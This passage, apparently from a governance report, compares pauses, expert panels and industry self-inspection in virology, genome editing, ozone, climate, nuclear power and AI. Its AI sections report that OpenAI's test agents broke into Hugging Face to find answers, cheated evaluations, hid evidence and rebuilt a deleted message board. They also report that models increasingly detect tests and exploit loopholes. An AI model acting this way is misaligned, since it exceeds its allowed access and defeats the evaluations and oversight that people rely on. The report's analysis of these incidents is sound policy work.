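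No breach of the pause is publicly known. The pause covered a narrow set of experiments that few laboratories could do, and the people best placed to do them had signed. Like the biologists of 1974, they would have had trouble publishing any work that breached it. The way it ended was a problem, because the signatories judged for themselves whether they had met their aims. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. He also complained that researchers and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the meetings held during the pause. An editorial in *Nature* agreed that an independent analysis was missing, and said that a formal risk assessment of the sort used in the nuclear industry would have helped. But it credited the pause with closer scrutiny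 of the claimed health benefits and better explanations of safety precautions.

Michael Osterholm, who sat on the advisory board and published CIDRAP's news service, thought the research was worth doing and trusted Fouchier and Kawaoka to do it. But he said that "all we have to do is be wrong once," and he worried that less careful laboratories might copy their work.

When the pause ended, researchers' funding determined who could restart. Fouchier planned to resume within weeks the work that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for the US government to finish its guidelines. Two days after the announcement, the heads of NIH and its infectious disease institute said that all US-funded researchers, at home and overseas, had agreed not to resume until the guidelines were finished (Collins and Fauci (2013), in *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium*).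 They also called this an agreement, but a researcher who refused would have been defying the agency that paid for the work.

### How the US government took over

The U.S. Government (2014) imposed the next halt in October 2014, after safety incidents at federal laboratories that year. It stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily through the air between mammals, and asked researchers with other funders to pause voluntarily. In answers to common questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that it had stopped existing work under contracts, where it was buying a service, but had asked only for a voluntary pause in work under grants. NIH had initially written to the leaders of 18 projects. Agency heads could make exceptions for work urgently necessary for public health or national security.

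Officials said at the outset that the pause would end when there was a new federal policy on this research, which they intended to finish within a year. That condition was clearer than the one the influenza researchers had set, but the government still missed its target. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department had a process for reviewing individual projects before funding them.

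A broader set of review rules, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to stop federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and replace those rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), NIH told researchers to identify such work in their own projects and withdrew its notice on how to apply the 2024 policy. In June NIH announced it would terminate some foreign projects and suspend others.

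Deciding which projects counted as dangerous was difficult. In July NIH suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 that concerned the disease. NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. In a letter on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology objected that NIH had stopped research long recognised as essential to public health (ASM (2025)).

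People who wanted stricter limits were unhappy as well. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the list included almost no research on viruses, the main concern since 2012. It quoted an accusation that NIH's virology officers had "simply nullified" the order by failing to report dangerous projects. That is one critic's allegation, and a vague definition applied in a hurry could also explain the list. Either way, the government relied on researchers and programme officers to flag work that they had reasons to protect. An AI body that asked developers to identify their dangerous training runs would have the same problem.

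The replacement rules finally came out in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. The lead scientist on each proposal must declare in writing whether the work meets or might meet this definition. For a borderline project, a committee at the scientist's institution assesses the risks and benefits, and then a single national board advises the funding agency. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work isn't dangerous. A scientist or institution can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding for a false declaration.

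Audits should make it harder to keep risky projects off the list by not reporting them, but the system was untested when the policy appeared. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH told researchers that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until the board was set up and NIH had issued detailed guidance, due in November. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argued that the country should spend money on making such research safe instead of prohibiting it.

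Like NIH's 1976 guidelines, the policy relies on federal money for its penalties. Institutions that take none are "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and the government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous work would need new legislation. The scientists' 2012 pause was much shorter, but it was broader in one respect, since it applied to every signatory regardless of who paid for the research.

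### The genome editing summits

Genome editing means changing an organism's DNA at chosen places. CRISPR-Cas9, a tool biologists developed in the early 2010s, made this much easier. In somatic editing, doctors change some of a patient's cells to treat a disease, and the changes affect only that patient. Heritable editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting person can pass the changes on to their children.

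In December 2015 the US National Academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a three-day international summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organising committee then published a statement saying that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Even then, the committee said, it should go ahead only under a regulator's oversight. The committee found that no proposed use met these criteria.

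Scientists can investigate whether the safety condition has been met. The consensus condition is much less precise, because the committee didn't say whose agreement counted or how anyone would know they had it. This vagueness probably made the statement easier to accept, both for people who wanted a permanent ban and for people who wanted to proceed carefully. The statement also put nobody in charge of deciding whether a scientist had met the conditions.

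A second summit opened in Hong Kong in November 2018. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, chaired it. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge recall in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that the committee learned on arrival that one of its invited speakers, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had already edited human embryos, and that twin girls had been born a month earlier. He Jiankui had targeted the gene for CCR5, a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none had publicly raised the alarm.

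A few committee members questioned him and concluded that he had acted irresponsibly, because the 2015 conditions had not been met. In the interest of scientific openness, they still let him speak to about 400 participants, nearly 100 reporters and photographers, and more than a million people watching online. Baltimore then told the audience that the experiment was irresponsible and that "there has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

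### Punishment, and the calls for a moratorium

Scientists could condemn He Jiankui, but only his employer and the Chinese state could punish him. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. By then a third child with edited genes had been born. Chinese guidelines had already ruled out pregnancies with edited embryos but carried no serious penalty, so prosecutors had to use a general law on medical practice. In 2021 China made implanting an edited human embryo a specific crime.

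The summit's organisers took a less restrictive position than many people expected. In their 2018 statement they repeated that clinical use was irresponsible for now, but added that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway", meaning a list of what scientists would have to show before a clinical trial. Some colleagues wanted a firmer limit, and in March 2019 Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing in the clinic. The group included two of CRISPR's pioneers and Paul Berg, who had led the moratorium of 1974. They proposed that governments commit to allowing no such editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that a country could permit a specific use if it first gave public notice, discussed the issue internationally and found broad agreement among its own people.

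That plan would have moved the decision from scientists to governments and replaced an open-ended "not yet" with a date. No international moratorium followed. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee, and in July 2019 its director-general said that regulators everywhere should allow no further work of this kind until people had properly considered its implications. In 2021 the committee recommended an international registry of research and a confidential way to report suspected abuses, an obvious response to the scientists who had known and kept quiet. But WHO cannot inspect a clinic or punish anyone in a member country, so it depends on national governments to act on the reports it receives.

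A third summit, in London in 2023, kept the earlier position. Its organisers wrote that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time" and that neither the safety standards nor the rules for governing it were in place.

### Did the norm fail?

Baltimore's verdict is hard to dispute as a description of 2018. The statement did not stop a scientist who knew the field well enough to be invited to the summit, and no one was checking whether people complied. In a scientific community, colleagues are supposed to do informally what inspectors would do, but those who knew what was happening did not tell anyone who could stop it.

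The case can also be read more favourably, since scientists condemned He Jiankui almost at once and hardly anyone tried to follow him. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced that he wanted to create edited babies, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature and he is not known to have gone ahead. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, writing several years later, knew of no further attempts. Each had chaired a summit and so had good reason to present the summits as a success, yet they are "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint". They also point out that the scientific community cannot monitor such work around the world.

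The restraint has other plausible explanations. The 2015 statement noted that many countries already had bans on heritable editing. After 2019, anyone tempted to copy He Jiankui knew he had gone to prison. Demand was also low, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. No one can say how much of the restraint each explains.

The statement was probably most useful after the breach. Because the committee had published its conditions three years earlier, its members could immediately judge the experiment against them instead of arguing about what the standard should have been. The published conditions also made it difficult to present the case as a scientific disagreement. So the norm made punishment quicker and more certain, but did much less to prevent the offence.

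Whether this is good enough depends on how much damage one breach can do. He Jiankui's experiment exposed three children, and perhaps their descendants, to unjustifiable risks, but it did not endanger the rest of the world. If an engineered virus escaped, or a developer lost control of a highly capable AI model, the harm could spread widely even if everyone else had complied. A norm that most people follow is therefore much more valuable for risks that grow with the number of offenders than for risks that one offender can create alone.

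AI models used in biology already provide a small example. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left known human viruses out of its training data to make it less useful for building weapons. Within a month of publication, a user put the viral data back and posted the altered model online. Participants discussed the case at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting of Asilomar in 2025, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The meeting ended without a joint statement, but over the next three months participants drafted and endorsed 27 separate ones, called entreaties.

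### Companies that want to edit embryos

When He Jiankui made his announcement, few people expected to make money from heritable editing. By 2025 several start-ups were working on it. Preventive, an American company, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and another, Manhattan Genomics, said it wanted to correct mutations that cause disease. Neither claimed to be ready to start a pregnancy. They couldn't lawfully run a clinical trial in the United States anyway, because since 2015 Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for one. But a company could look for a country with looser rules, and the summit committees have no authority to stop it.

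In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Industry groups rarely seek long bans on technology so close to their own, but this moratorium served the interests of the Alliance's members. They develop treatments for existing patients, so it would restrict them very little, and a scandal over edited babies could turn regulators and the public against them too. A limit on AI training runs, by contrast, would apply to frontier developers' main product.

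### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists began campaigning against mirror life much earlier in the technology's development. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms. In December 2024, when nobody had built one, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that they thought it would take at least a decade. They warned that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might not keep it in check. They recommended that nobody create one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

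Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror cells themselves and gave up that goal. As with Boyer and Cohen in 1974, this made the warning harder to dismiss as an attempt to hold back competitors. Scientists continued the discussion at an international conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. The US government added the creation of mirror organisms to its definition of dangerous research in a footnote to its July 2026 policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who writes for a group campaigning against such research, welcomed the footnote as in line with what many of the *Science* signatories had been thinking.

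A scientific warning became a condition of federal funding in about nineteen months. It helped the campaigners that mirror bacteria did not exist yet, that no company was selling them, and that researchers could still study individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The footnote does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money, so the limit still depends partly on voluntary restraint. That restraint will be harder to maintain if researchers overcome the remaining technical obstacles and building a mirror bacterium takes months instead of a decade.

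## Agreeing on the evidence: expert panels on ozone, climate and AI

People will accept a halt or a shared limit only if they first accept there is a danger. The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* disagreed about whether the danger had arrived, and their employers also have commercial reasons to disagree. Governments had similar trouble agreeing on the dangers of ozone depletion and climate change, so they appointed expert panels to assess the evidence. On ozone, governments twice responded to a panel's findings with much stricter binding limits within about a year.

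### How a climate assessment is written

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It assesses research that other scientists have published and does none of its own. Governments first agree on a report's outline. The secretariat then asks them and other organisations to nominate authors, according to the chapter *order of scientific assessment*. Hicks and Ward explain that the authors are unpaid. The bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, picks them from the nominees and other experts known for their work.

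Under the IPCC's (2018) procedures, experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second. An older version of the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* allowed eight weeks for the expert review alone. The lead authors remain responsible for the final text. The IPCC (2024) also appoints review editors, who must ensure that an annex describes any significant remaining scientific disagreements.

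Governments have most control over the short summary for policymakers. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* explains that they approve it line by line. They do this by consensus, so one country can hold up a sentence. They accept the full chapters without debating the wording. However, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), authors can change the chapters afterwards to keep them consistent with the summary, so a compromise over one sentence can alter the scientific text behind it.

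In March 2023 delegates from 195 nations spent a week on the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that big emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened it. The chapter *politics of approval* lists earlier chances for governments to shape a report: the election of the bureau, the outline, the nomination of authors and the reviews.

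This procedure gives the findings political weight, because a government that has approved every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. But the summary loses some information. In 2014 governments approving one summary removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the charts stayed in the longer report.

Scientists also leave things out when they cannot agree on a number. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. That range excluded the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow much faster, because the panel did not think it understood the process well enough to estimate it. The panel stated this openly, but many readers saw only the range. A consensus panel on AI would probably have the same weakness, and the least understood outcomes of AI include those that supporters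 of a slowdown fear most.

### How engineers tightened the ozone limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and industrial cleaning. They destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to review the limits at least every four years, and they set up panels to inform the reviews.

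One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, and another covers how its loss affects health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, judges how quickly industry can stop using each chemical. Governments appoint its leading members but do not approve the panels' reports line by line.

The technology panel works through committees on particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and firefighting. Many committee members have been engineers at companies that made or used the chemicals, although they serve as individuals. Governments needed them because officials had no good way to check a company's claim that it couldn't do without CFCs.

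Electronics manufacturers, for example, used a solvent called CFC-113 to wash circuit boards after soldering, and American military specifications effectively required it. Engineers from industry, the armed forces and the US Environmental Protection Agency agreed on a test of how clean a board had to be, so anyone could compare an alternative with CFC-113. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that a cleaner made from citrus peel worked. Other companies changed the soldering process so boards needed no washing at all. Engineers from companies like these told the solvents committee what had worked, and took other members' methods back to their factories.

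The panel's findings directly shaped the limits. In 1989 it concluded that industry could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, and in June 1990 governments agreed to eliminate them by that year. In 1991 it found that developed countries could stop almost all use between 1995 and 1997, and in November 1992 governments moved the deadline for those countries to the start of 1996. Developing countries had more time. Developed countries had already stopped producing halons, which are used to fight fires, in 1994. The halon committee had found that tests, training and leaks released much more of the gas than firefighting did, and that users could recycle what they already had.

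This speed was possible because governments can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers without a new round of ratification. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every member. If governments cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, with some conditions. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

The panel's experts also judge requests for exemptions against criteria that governments agreed in 1992. A use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and have no feasible alternative. Governments then make the decision. The process worked less well where users had little to gain from change. American strawberry growers kept using methyl bromide, a soil pesticide, under a similar exemption for about a decade after the 2005 deadline.

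Countries have eliminated about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2022 the science panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica.

### Why climate limits are weaker

Climate scientists agree at least as firmly as ozone scientists did, and reached agreement through a more elaborate process, but the resulting limits are much weaker. The 1992 climate convention set no binding cuts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for developed countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target.

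The number of emitters is part of the reason. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. Every country, by contrast, burns fossil fuels, in hundreds of millions of vehicles, boilers and power stations.

The costs of acting differed even more. CFCs brought in roughly 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and some governments depend on selling them. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. The Paris Agreement has funding for developing countries but no trade penalty for leaving.

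The third difference was that engineers soon had working substitutes for most uses of CFCs, while coal and oil had no cheap substitutes when climate negotiations began. As solar panels and batteries have become cheaper, countries have adopted them quickly even without strict emissions limits, which suggests that the lack of substitutes held back climate action more than any lack of scientific agreement did.

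Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but the cost of limiting it looks more like that of limiting fossil fuels, because a limit on training would restrict the developers' main source of growth. It also lacks a substitute, meaning a way to train equally useful models that people could reliably control. UN experts concluded in July 2026 that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. An AI version of the technology panel could therefore compare safety measures, but it could not yet tell governments that developers have a safe alternative.

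### The two international AI panels

The International AI Safety Report is the older of the two. Governments commissioned it in 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and the British government provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The International AI Safety Report assesses research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose useless measures if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. The 2026 edition reported that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in tests. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for test answers. The report was right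 about the general problem, but OpenAI could not have learned from a literature review that the problem had started in its own training runs.

The UN General Assembly created the other panel by a resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over objections from the United States. The members come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), they write annual reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. They also write shorter briefs on urgent topics. Military AI is outside their mandate, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

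| Panel | Who chooses the experts | Who controls the text | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone technology panel | Governments appoint the leading members | The experts | Every year, with a full assessment every four years |
| IPCC | An elected bureau, largely from governments' nominations | Authors write it; governments approve the summary line by line | About every five to eight years, plus special reports |
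| International AI Safety Report | The chair's team; governments nominate an advisory panel | The experts | About once a year, plus shorter updates |
| UN panel on AI | The General Assembly | The experts | Once a year, plus briefs |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The panel warned above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and added that governments that wait for conclusive evidence may miss their chance to act. The report covers seven domains, from the economy to child safety, so frontier training is only one of its concerns. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027.

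Neither panel needs governments to approve its wording, so both can publish quickly and avoid the bargaining that weakens IPCC summaries. But governments also have not committed themselves to the findings. The US objection is a particular problem because American companies would have to carry out most of any slowdown.

The two panels are also less independent of each other than they appear, because Bengio leads both. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties give a developer or government an easy reason to dismiss a finding, even though they don't prove it wrong. The IPCC's procedures exist partly to prevent this.

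### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September 2026, nine weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It concluded that stopping the agents involved in the break-in did not show that people would stay in control of more capable ones.

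The panel distinguished two kinds of failure. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a mistake, and a more competent system would fail this way less often. OpenAI's agents instead consistently tried to cheat on the evaluation and hide the evidence, a goal nobody had given them, and a more competent system could do this more successfully.

It also found that several layers of protection had failed at once: "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response" (quoted in Common Dreams, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*). Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, add that after OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

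The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon one might happen, and it made no recommendations. It listed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, which is a good argument for having an international panel examine the incidents.

Some scientists read the same events differently. About 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called in October for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The UN panel had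 accepted part of LeCun's point, saying the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The remaining dispute is whether better engineering would be enough, and one incident cannot settle it.

### What a panel could do for a training run

The UN panel has already done one of the three jobs a panel might do here by publishing a shared account of an incident. The brief gives governments and rival developers a common set of facts from a group that none of the companies appointed.

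Defining a danger threshold is harder because it requires both a measurement and a judgement about acceptable risk. In climate policy, governments made the judgement when they set the goals of 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming in Paris. They then asked the IPCC how much difference the half degree would make, and it reported back in 2018. An AI panel could likewise report what a model can do once it passes a certain test, and leave governments or developers to decide whether that is too dangerous.

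In September 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Someone would have to decide whether a threshold had been crossed, and a scientific panel is an obvious candidate. But the panel would need a test that developers could not easily train their models to pass or fail, and such a test is harder to design as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

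Neither AI panel can currently say that the evidence justifies a halt. The UN panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, and the International AI Safety Report avoids specific recommendations. In its brief, the UN panel neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as reassuring. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but a developer and a critic could both cite it, one to continue a run and the other to stop it.

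One way around this is to agree in advance on what finding would trigger a halt, and to ask the panel only whether that finding has been made. The ozone exemptions work roughly this way, since governments set the criteria and experts make the technical judgements. A panel could do this and stay neutral, provided that developers had already bound themselves to respect its answer, but no such commitment exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators can currently "look and warn, but not stop".

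### Slow reports and fast models

Assessing ozone every four years was frequent enough because factories took years to change and the chemicals stayed in the air for decades. Some AI assessments keep a similar pace. Stanford University's AI100 project published its third report in November 2026, and Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) notes that the project reports every five years.

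Developers release new models much faster than expert panels publish full reports. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, all between the first and second editions of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team recognised the problem and published two shorter updates that autumn.

According to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, the UN panel found that the complexity of tasks AI models can accomplish has been doubling every few months. If complexity doubled every six months, it would quadruple between annual reports and grow about 250-fold in the four years between ozone assessments. A yearly report is too infrequent to show whether a particular training run is safe, since the run may start and finish between two editions.

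Panels are better suited to judging methods and safeguards than to judging the latest model, because some findings still apply after that model is replaced. If a training method rewards cheating, for example, that is likely to matter for the next model too. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If building is consistently faster, outside experts can expect to reach their verdict late.

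### Getting the companies' data

The ozone panels could draw on evidence that no company controlled, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Outsiders have no comparable way to measure what happened during an AI training run, because the evidence is in logs on the developer's own computers.

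The UN panel based its brief on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and other research. METR's review was never meant to be a full inquiry into the causes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* similarly finds that the investigations into this year's incidents were voluntary and too limited to answer important questions. Officials in California said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for sharing lessons from serious incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026), but a panel would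 still depend on what developers chose to report.

One remedy is to include engineers from the AI developers, as the ozone committees included engineers from industry. Guterres has encouraged experts at frontier AI companies to engage with the panel. They know things that outsiders cannot learn from published research. However, many of the ozone engineers worked for companies that bought CFCs and were happy to replace them, whereas an engineer at a frontier developer would be assessing their employer's main product. Engineers from companies that use AI, or that have to defend themselves against it, might be more candid, but they would know less about training.

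The other remedy is legal power. The EU appointed a scientific panel in June 2026 to help enforce its AI Act. After a special meeting in October, the panel contributed questions to formal requests for information that the EU's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says these covered every time a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed afterwards. The AI Office can fine a company that withholds the information. Britain has no equivalent. In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed statutory powers for model access and the power to stop among the gaps in British law. The UN panel has a much wider membership than the EU's, but no regulator that can demand answers on its behalf.

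## Inspecting and disciplining members: nuclear power, chemicals and securities

The expert panels on ozone, climate and AI could assess evidence but could not inspect or punish companies. American nuclear utilities, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers have each set up a body to inspect and discipline their members, and the three bodies differ greatly in their powers and results.

### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

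In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's requirements was not enough and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In 2007 INPO had 27 members, whose dues paid most of its $81.6 million budget, and its board consisted entirely of senior utility executives.

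INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of 15 to 20 people. Some are INPO staff and others are engineers and reactor operators on loan from other utilities, which lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The team watches operators work in a control-room simulator, looks at maintenance and radiation protection, and judges how well managers run the plant. It compares its findings with objectives that INPO and the industry write together, which are often stricter than the law. At a final meeting the team lists strengths and weaknesses and gives the utility's chief executive a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The next team checks whether the utility has fixed the problems.

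INPO keeps its reports and grades from the public, but other chief executives learn whose plants are doing badly. Claims Journal (2010) reported that chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where those with poorly performing plants have to answer for the results. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors and knew less about two of its coal units.

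INPO also shares its reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer sponsored by the utilities, which reads them for problems that could affect a member's cover. If a member refuses to fix a serious problem, INPO can take the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. By 2007 INPO had never suspended a member, but the threat is serious because a suspended utility would struggle to get insurance.

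### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, was a stubborn member of INPO. The case is unusually well documented because Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, a confidential letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate.

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's leaders that supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct poor work. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that its standards were "unacceptably low". The inspectors had counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved staff performance, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In April 1986 INPO sent a small team to check progress, and Pate met Everett and Austin privately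 after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. The NRC was also pressing the company. It criticised management's "defensive attitude" that June, and its chairman met Everett privately in November. INPO saw some improvement that autumn and raised the grade to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. When their complaints to managers had no effect, the engineers went to the NRC. Witnesses interviewed for the company's own investigation described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

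So INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly run and had repeatedly warned the right people, but it could not make them act. It also did not know how bad the problems were. Operators are unlikely to fall asleep while inspectors are watching, and Pate wrote that the company had not been fully truthful with INPO. When INPO asked to see the interviews in December 1987, the company at first refused.

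INPO had more influence after the shutdown. The company's first recovery plan put most of the blame on the operators. In September the NRC's chairman rebuked the company's executives and said the plant would not restart soon (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987)), and INPO gave the plant another 5. In January 1988 Pate bypassed the executives and wrote to the chairman of a board committee. He blamed corporate management, pointed out that nobody at headquarters had been held to account, and asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin told the NRC that senior management accepted full responsibility. Within months the company had a new chief executive, and the plant restarted in 1989.

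Pate's 1988 letter was harsher than his earlier ones, but the company's position had also changed. In 1986 the executives could ignore INPO while the reactors kept running. By 1988 the reactors had been idle for nine months, and only the NRC could let them restart, which gave the board a strong reason to listen.

### How much credit INPO deserves

The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, is more favourable than the Peach Bottom case alone would suggest. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews and judged self-regulation in the nuclear industry a surprising success. His title refers to the way an accident at any one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, points to a financial tie as well, since a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, in effect makes the utilities insure one another against a nuclear accident.

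In the early 1980s, the typical nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced, and its reactor shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

These are INPO's own figures, and every plant belonged to INPO, so there are no non-member plants to compare. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits more recent gains to the utilities, the NRC and INPO together. Even Jeff Place of INPO said the utilities' teams deserve most of the credit, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Utilities also had a commercial reason to do much of what INPO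 wanted, because a reactor that shuts down less often sells more electricity.

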